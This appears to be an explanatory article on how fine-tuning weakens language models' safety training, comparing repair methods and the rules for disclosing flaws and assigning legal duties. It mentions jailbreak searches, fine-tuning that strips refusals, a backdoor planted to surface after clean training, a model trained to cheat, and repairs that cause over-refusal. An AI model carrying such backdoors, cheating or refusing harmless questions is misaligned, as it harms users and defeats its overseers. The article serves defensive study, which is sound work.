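Wx + λ v (v·Wx)

where v·Wx measures how strongly the layer's output already points along v, and λ sets the strength of the patch. If that measure is 10 and λ is 0.2, the patch raises it to 12 and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. In the version below, each layer has its own direction. The company can store the patch as an adapter.

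The table gives average scores out of 100 for the fine-tuned models before and after the patch, with the original chat model's score in brackets. Higher is better in every column.

| Derivatives | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyberattack help | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (eight) | 50.9 → 59.3 (55.8) | 56.1 → 59.1 (61.0) | 30.0 → 27.9 (27.4) | 7.3 → 7.3 (16.9) |
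| Qwen3 1.7B (four) | 64.7 → 68.2 (64.0) | 60.1 → 69.0 (62.3) | 26.3 → 24.4 (46.4) | 22.0 → 22.6 (31.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (four) | 66.0 → 67.2 (64.6) | 66.6 → 70.5 (74.9) | 31.3 → 26.9 (35.1) | 23.1 → 24.7 (36.5) |
| Qwen3.5 27B (four) | 52.7 → 58.3 (55.0) | 66.6 → 69.6 (66.5) | 41.1 → 33.5 (44.6) | 43.0 → 40.5 (51.4) |

The patch improved both kinds of refusal in all four groups, but each group also accepted fewer harmless requests. In the largest models, acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 points, which was more than either kind of refusal improved. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing more of everything. The patch also restored almost none of the general ability that the models had lost in fine-tuning.

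The averages hide some failures, since three of the eight small Llama derivatives scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower overall after the patch. Another version of the patch, which used a single direction for all layers, raised the small Qwen models' score on cyberattacks by 26.8 points but cut their acceptance of harmless requests by 21.8. The results also depend heavily on the prompts used to calculate v. When the researchers recalculated v for two derivatives that had responded badly, using everyday instructions as the harmless prompts, both accepted more harmless requests than before the patch and still refused slightly more of the harmful ones.

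The formula also implies that the patch can do little if fine-tuning has left almost no activity along v to amplify. This fits Han and Takahashi's observation that models whose makers had tried to remove refusal often changed less than models built for safety.

They compared the patch with two existing repairs on the small Llama models. SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's activity while it runs, increased refusals of harmful requests by 5.8 points but reduced acceptance of harmless ones by 13.8 points. RESTA, which adds a set of safety changes to the weights, increased refusals by 5.9 points and acceptance by 1.6. The new patch had the largest gain in refusals (8.5 points) but the same overall gain as RESTA, so a company worried about excessive refusals might reasonably prefer RESTA.

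All these differences depend on judges that often disagreed. When Han and Takahashi scored the same replies with one judge instead of a majority of three, the patch's effect on refusals in the small models sometimes changed from a gain to a loss. They also took the prompts for calculating v and for testing from the same collections, so the gains might be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

### Which repairs a company can use

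A company often can't use a given repair because it lacks something the repair requires. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeTune, the software library used to produce the earlier figures on a small medical Llama model. SafeTune sorts more than thirty methods into four groups.

| Repair | What the company needs | Work involved | Result |
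|---|---|---|---|
| Add safety changes back to the weights | The fine-tuned model and versions of its ancestor with and without safety training | Seconds of arithmetic | A repaired model |
| Fine-tune again with safety constraints | The base model and the company's own training data | Hours of training | A new model |
| Unlearn harmful behaviour | The fine-tuned model, examples to forget and examples to keep | Further training | A repaired model |
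| Steer the model's activity while it runs | Any model whose activity the company can change, and suitable directions | Calibration | The same model with an added control |

The arithmetic in the first row is simple. If θ₁ are the weights after safety training and θ₀ the weights before it, the repaired model is

θ + γ(θ₁ − θ₀)

where θ are the fine-tuned weights and γ sets how much of the safety training to add back. A company that downloaded someone else's derivative can do this if the original laboratory published both versions. It can't use the second method, because it doesn't have the training data.

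Seth and colleagues point out that researchers have usually tested each method on their own damaged model, with their own judge. Published results therefore don't show which method works best. SafeTune averages the refusal rates from seven tests of harmful requests and separately reports how often the model refuses 1,000 harmless prompts that sound alarming. Without the second figure, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

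### Repair with a single example

The smallest repair uses one training example. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 256 harmful requests with written refusals and used an algorithm to choose the most useful pair. The pair was a question about getting past security checks and a two-sentence refusal. They trained damaged models on it ten times over.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that three models answered. The researchers damaged each model in two ways, with 100 harmful examples and with ordinary conversation summaries.

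| Model | Original | After harmful examples | Repaired | After summaries | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

All three models ended up safer than they were originally, though Mistral and Qwen still answered at least a tenth of the harmful requests. The repair hardly affected the models' performance on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for. Repairing a Llama 2 model trained to write database queries took about a minute of computing, while one rival method with equally good results took almost two and a half hours. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the repair used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service requires, and reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered from 12.4% to zero.

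Zhang and colleagues explain this with gradients, which also account for how a harmless example can make unsafe answers more probable. The main directions of the refusal's gradient are almost exactly opposite to those of harmful examples, so each training step on the refusal makes many unsafe answers less probable.

A single example can't teach a model everything it should refuse, so the model must have kept most of what it needed. This fits the evidence that old behaviour stays available after fine-tuning. But refusals that return this easily may disappear just as easily in the next round of training. Neither the refusal rates nor the ability scores would show whether the model had started to refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as those pharmacists ask every day.

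### Repair for a specialised field

General refusals are only part of the problem for a medical or legal assistant, as Chhabra and colleagues showed with models that refused obvious harm but answered harmful requests from their own field. Their repair, SPECTRA, resembles the Safety Direction Adapter but tries to leave harmless requests alone. They run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and find the few directions that account for most of a layer's output. If h is the layer's output on a new prompt and Π keeps only the part of it along those directions, the repaired layer produces

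h + α (r·Πh) r

where r is the original chat model's refusal direction and α sets the strength. On a harmful prompt, much of h should pass through Π, and the layer pushes the model towards refusing. On a harmless one, little should pass through, and the layer should behave almost as before. A harmless question about overdoses might still resemble a harmful one closely enough to trigger the push.

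In a preliminary experiment without Π, the researchers repaired a medical version of Llama 2 using either the original model's refusal direction or the medical model's own. Before the repair, an automated jailbreak search succeeded 31% of the time. Using the original model's direction cut this to 4%, while using the medical model's own cut it only to 25%. This is a reason for companies to keep a copy of the model they started from.

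Chhabra and colleagues report that the full method substantially improved refusals of harmful requests in several fine-tuned models, while barely changing wrongful refusals or specialist knowledge. It needs no harmful examples from the model's specialist field, which are scarce for law and finance. But the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, and SPECTRA has not had the kind of independent testing that exposed TAR's weaknesses.

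### A test for whether a fix lasts

A company can test a fix on its own model without waiting for such comparisons. Suppose the pharmacy chain repairs its assistant so that it stops helping customers alter prescriptions. The chain should measure the failure rate before and after the repair, then again after a round of unrelated training and after quantization. It should put an unrepaired copy through the same steps, because later training can change the failure rate even without a repair. The figures below are invented.

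| Stage | Unrepaired copy | Repaired copy | Share of the fix that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the repair | 41% | 3% | 100% |
| After training on the staff handbook | 38% | 12% | 68% |
| After quantization to 4 bits | 40% | 21% | 50% |

The last column gives the gap between the two copies at each stage as a percentage of the original 38-point gap. After the handbook training, for example, the gap is 26 points, or about 68% of the original.

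Detecting a small return of the flaw, such as a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%, takes around 1,000 prompts per version. Tests at every stage of the chain should also include harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. If the repaired copy refuses these too, its low failure rate is much weaker evidence that the fix worked.

The remedy depends on the stage at which the flaw returns. If the failure rate jumps after quantization, rounding may have erased the small changes that fixed the flaw. The chain could then keep the repair as a separate adapter at higher precision, or leave the most affected layers uncompressed. If the rate rises after the handbook training, the chain can repeat the repair after each round of training, then quantize the model and test the quantized version again.

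## Who learns of a flaw, and who has to fix it?

Companies that build on a base model have no reliable way of learning about its flaws, and few have a clear legal duty to fix them. The pharmacy chain can test whether a fix lasts only if it has heard of the flaw.

### Following one report

Suppose an outside researcher finds that the base model behind the pharmacy assistant overstates safe doses for small children. If she had instead found a security hole in an ordinary software library, she would tell the library's maintainers privately and give them time to repair it before she went public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. An authorised organisation would give the hole an identifier in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the main public catalogue of security holes. Related registers list each hole's severity score and the affected products in a standard format,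 so companies can quickly check whether they use one and install the corrected version. Cattell and colleagues describe about 30 years of practice behind this routine, which the EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes compulsory for software manufacturers.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a model may find nobody to report it to. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people who find flaws usually either email the developer and never hear what happened, or shame the company on social media. Many AI companies also use legal terms to discourage outsiders from probing their models, so researchers may risk being sued or losing their accounts.

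The CVE catalogue is little help with a flaw such as a wrong dose, because it covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit. Even some exploitable weaknesses don't fit. Cattell and colleagues found only two entries for machine-learning systems in 2024. When a security company found a way round Cylance's malware detector, the discovery led to an official notice but no CVE entry. EchoLeak, the hole in Microsoft's Copilot, did get a CVE identifier, but it resembled an ordinary security hole, since outsiders could use it to steal data from one company's product.

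If the report reaches the base model's developer, the developer has to decide whether it describes a flaw or an ordinary mistake. Cattell and colleagues warn that a developer can reject a valid report by claiming that the error rate is within normal limits, a claim that outsiders often can't check. A developer that accepts the report will probably correct the next version. It can also replace the model on its own servers, but people who have downloaded the flawed weights can keep using them.

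It also can't easily warn the pharmacy chain, which may not be on any customer list. The chain may have downloaded a compressed copy from an intermediary, and its staff may not know exactly which version they have.

Even if the warning arrives, a corrected model is harder to install than a corrected library. A new version of a library usually accepts the same commands, so the software around it keeps working. But the chain trained its adapter, BA, to work with the old weights, W. If the developer publishes corrected weights W′, the chain can use W′ + BA, but the correction and the adapter may interfere with each other, as the changes in two merged models can. It is safer to fine-tune, quantize and test the assistant again, but a small company may not have the budget.

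Customers are the last to learn of the flaw, if they learn of it at all. A parent who is told the wrong dose by a pharmacy chain's AI system doesn't know which model it runs on, so she complains to the chain. The chain may correct that one answer without telling the developer, in which case other companies using the same base model never hear of the problem.

### Proposals for sharing reports

In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel, Percy Liang and others propose a standard form for reporting flaws, along with rules of conduct for the people who look for them, such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy. They also want companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow those rules.

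Their most ambitious idea is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearing house that would record known flaws and what developers had done about them. Appel argues for it on the grounds that flaws are often "transferable", meaning a flaw in one system may also exist in others with similar training data or a similar design. A report to one developer should therefore also reach other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

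Cattell and colleagues focus on how to decide what counts as a flaw. In their process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the developer first writes a fuller model card that states the model's purpose and limits, and reports are judged against that card. An automated check tries to reproduce the reported problem, and an independent panel settles disputes between the person reporting it and the developer. The panel is also meant to protect developers, because a report of bias can rest on a biased selection of examples.

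The process can also cover uses that the developer never planned. Suppose the base model's card excludes medical advice. The developer could then dismiss the dosing report as out of scope. But if many pharmacies use the model for dosing anyway, Cattell and colleagues would add that use to the scope, and the report would count.

Both proposals borrow from software security, but secrecy works differently for models. Maintainers of a software library keep a vulnerability secret until users can install a fix. A flaw in published weights may never be safe to disclose, because old copies stay vulnerable for as long as people use them. Sharing a jailbreak for a popular base model is therefore risky, since warning thousands of companies is close to announcing it publicly. Nobody gains by exploiting the dosing error, so a clearing house could publish it immediately.

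In April 2025, Longpre's team was planning a prototype website for reports and discussing a trial of the centre with possible partners. Cattell and colleagues had also announced a trial of their process.

The EU has since made some reporting compulsory, though for a different purpose. Under the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, developers of the most advanced models must tell the authorities about serious incidents and possible corrections, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The researcher's finding about doses might not qualify, because a test result is not an incident. Even if the developer did report it to the authorities, the pharmacy chain wouldn't necessarily find out.

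### Tracing a model's descendants

A warning can reach the right companies only if someone knows which models were built from the flawed one. Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, found out how much work it takes to trace these models by hand. They started from PLIP, a public model that matches medical images with text. Its developers had trained it partly on 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge collection from the web. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in that collection.

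The researchers searched papers and model cards for anything built with PLIP and found at least four published medical models, including one that predicts features of breast tumours. They showed that PLIP's developers had not rigorously filtered their share of the images for illegal material, but didn't show that this share contained any. PLIP also used data from Twitter, which later changed its terms, so the four models may have inherited a legal problem.

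Reviewing each of the four took at least two hours, and the whole investigation took more than 60. At two hours each, checking the 170,000 models built on Qwen would take 340,000 hours, or about 170 years of full-time work.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a "unified model record", a file in a standard format that lists the models and datasets a model was made from, with their version numbers. If the pharmacy assistant's record lists a compressed model, and that model's record lists the original, a program can follow the links and automatically warn the developers along the chain. Programmers already have similar tools that check a project's libraries for known security holes. Companies could keep private records and combine them with the public ones.

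The project had published just over 50 records by the time of the paper, covering a tiny share of released models. Hugging Face shows its own family trees of models, but these depend on what uploaders declare.

Even a complete family tree would only show where a flaw might be. Since many flaws don't carry over, many warnings would be false alarms. To be useful, a warning would need to include the test prompts that revealed the flaw, so the chain could run them on its own assistant.

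### Inferring lineage from the model itself

When a record is missing or wrong, a model's behaviour may still reveal its origins. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for inferring them without access to the weights. The method relies on fine-tuning raising the probability a model assigns to the examples it was trained on, and on any model fine-tuned from that one inheriting much of the increase.

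The method gives each model m an input x with a known answer y, and calculates

S_m(x, y) = average of log p_m(next piece of y) over the whole answer

A higher value means that the model finds the answer more probable. For each task, such as translation, the researchers average the change in S from a possible parent f to a possible child m. They call this change δ. If f really is the parent, m should fit one task much better than f does, the task used in the last round of fine-tuning, and the other tasks about equally well. The score for "f is the parent of m" is therefore

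s = largest δ − the greater of (second-largest δ, size of the most negative δ)

Suppose a lab fine-tunes a base model on mathematics, then fine-tunes the result on translation. The scores below are invented and cover only these two tasks.

| Claim tested | δ for mathematics | δ for translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematics model is the parent of the translation model | 0.0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
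| The base model is the parent of the translation model | +0.9 | +0.6 | 0.3 |
| The translation model is the parent of the mathematics model | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The true parent scores highest, and the negative score in the last row rules out the reverse direction. Direction matters because a flaw passes only from parent to child. The full method, TRACE-Edge, scores every pair of models and then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

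It can fail when one task leaves a much stronger trace than another. If mathematics had raised the fit by 1.5 instead of 0.9, the base model would have scored 0.9, higher than the true parent. This worry is realistic because Ogawa and colleagues saw cases in which mathematics left a far larger trace than other tasks.

They tested the method on 25 family trees they had made from three base models, with seven or nine models in each tree. The table shows how often each method identified the correct parent. TRACE-Set, a second method from the same paper, lists the tasks each model seems to have learned and looks for a parent with exactly one task fewer.

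| Method | With the actual training examples | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Comparing the models' outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Assuming every model comes straight from the base model | 31.7% | 31.7% |

Someone tracing an inherited flaw will seldom have another company's training examples, so the last column shows the realistic case. In that case, TRACE-Edge was right a little more than half the time, and its lead over simply comparing outputs is small enough to be chance. On the trees that start from the largest base model, which has eight billion weights, it identified the correct parent only 23.3% of the time, which is worse than assuming that every model came directly from the base.

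The test conditions were also favourable. The researchers knew the original base model and every task used in fine-tuning, no model in the tree was missing, and none had been made by merging others. The service also has to return the probability of each word, which many commercial services don't.

Tracing a model's lineage is much easier with access to the weights. Measuring the distance between models' weights recovered every parent-child link in the trees, but not which model was the parent. A site such as Hugging Face could therefore check many declared family trees. Lineage is hard to check for commercial products that run on a company's own servers, where customers have to take the seller's word for which model a product is built on.

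### When does a modifier become responsible under EU law?

The AI Act sets duties for the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The law firm Orrick points out in its briefing *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after someone else fine-tunes the model. The European Commission tried to fill that gap in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

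Under these guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission (2025) uses computing power as an indicator:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the model is officially classified as posing systemic risk.

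The pharmacy chain is far below this threshold. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. Suppose the base model was trained on 15 trillion words and word pieces, and the chain's staff questions total 3 million, counting every pass through them. To cross the threshold with the same model, the chain would need 5 trillion, about 1.7 million times as much. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

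| Situation | Provider of the model | Duties as provider of the model |
|---|---|---|
| The chain modifies the model with less than a third of the original computing | Normally the original developer | The chain has none |
| The chain uses more than a third, and the model poses no systemic risk | The chain, for the modified version | Documentation, copyright policy and a summary of training data, all limited to the modification |
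| The chain uses more than a third, and the model poses systemic risk | The chain, for the modified version | The duties above, plus notifying the Commission and assessing and reducing systemic risks |
| The original developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, but the chain builds the model into a product for the EU market | The chain, even if it changes nothing | The full duties for that model |

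The last row could surprise a company that never reads the licence of a model it downloads.

Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much a model has learned but a poor measure of how much safety it has lost, because training on a hundred harmful examples can remove most refusals. Simple quantization, which rounds a model's weights, and merging, which averages the weights of several models, involve no training. A threshold based on computing power therefore doesn't capture their effects on a fix, such as the effect of quantization on R1-1776.

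A regulator could still treat a modification below the threshold as a significant change, because the threshold is only an indicator. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

This year's revision of the Act, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July and appears to have left the rule unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's briefing, lists no change to the treatment of modifiers among the amendments. The Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for uses such as employment and education and to August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. These rules apply to finished products rather than models, so they could eventually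 cover a company that only adds a prompt.

Even a company that counts as the provider may not have to fix a flaw. If its model poses no systemic risk, its duties cover only information and copyright. It must tell companies that build on the model about the model's capabilities and limitations, and keep that information up to date. Providers of free, open-source models don't owe those companies even this information, unless the model poses systemic risk. The pharmacy chain, which downloaded its model for free, may therefore have no right under these rules to be told about the dosing error.

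The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules, with fines if necessary, on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests three weeks later. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office still prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

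American state laws cover even fewer derivatives. California's SB 53 applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards that total. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model stays far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also target large developers of the most advanced models, not businesses like the pharmacy chain.

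### Should the duty fall on the original developer or the modifier?

Only the original developer can filter the training text or change the safety training, and one good repair at that stage can benefit every model later derived from the original. The developer also knows that people will fine-tune a model whose weights it publishes. The Commission holds modifiers responsible for very large changes partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how those changes will affect systemic risk. By the same reasoning, a developer should answer for effects it can foresee. Weakened safety is one of them, since researchers have known since 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

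One argument for making the modifier responsible for fixing flaws is that the original developer can't see how the modified model is used. Only the pharmacy chain knows that its assistant will answer questions about children's doses, and only the chain can test the compressed, tool-connected version its staff use. The chain also controls that version. Another argument is that if a developer had to answer for everything strangers did with its weights, it might stop publishing them, and small companies would lose the models they build on.

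Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue for dividing the duty. The original developer would test the base model on standard benchmarks and publish the results, and the modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. They would also replace the simple computing threshold with a combined test of whether a modification creates or increases a risk. A company whose modification met this test would also become the "manufacturer" of the modified model under EU product liability law, and could have to pay for damage that defects cause. Small companies would get simpler paperwork but remain liable.

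To decide who is at fault, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the base model and checking whether it has the same problem. If it behaves well under standard conditions, they think it is reasonable to blame the customisation.

This test works for a new flaw but can mislead when an old one returns. If the pharmacy assistant often helps customers alter prescriptions and the released base model almost never does, the chain gets all the blame, even if its training data was harmless and the developer's fix was easy to undo. The result would also point to the wrong company if the base model had a hidden behaviour like the one Hu and colleagues planted, which appeared only after clean training.

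A fairer comparison would include the same base model fine-tuned on another harmless dataset. If that version also helped alter prescriptions, the developer's fix was probably fragile. If it didn't, the chain should check its own data and settings.

### Testing the worst derivative before release

OpenAI has tried one way for an original developer to take responsibility for derivatives in advance. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it made and tested dangerous versions of them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges in a programming environment.

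The resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other models whose weights were already public, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a better safety test for published weights than checking whether the original model refuses, because TamperBench showed that a determined person can remove the refusals. But it depends on OpenAI's researchers being at least as good at this kind of training as later attackers, who will have newer methods and as much time as they like. Comparing each release with what is already public also has a weakness, because the total danger can grow a great deal over many releases even if each laboratory adds only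 slightly to it.

The study covers deliberate misuse in two fields, so an honest company can learn little from it about the effects of its own fine-tuning. He and colleagues later trained the smaller gpt-oss model to cheat on questions and to give harmful advice. OpenAI did not design its test to predict either behavior.

A developer could add a milder test at little expense. Before release, it could fine-tune the model on a few ordinary datasets, such as Dolly and Alpaca, using the settings it recommends to customers, and then compress the fine-tuned models to 4 bits. If it published how often each version still refused harmful requests, the pharmacy chain could compare base models by how well their safety training holds up after these changes.
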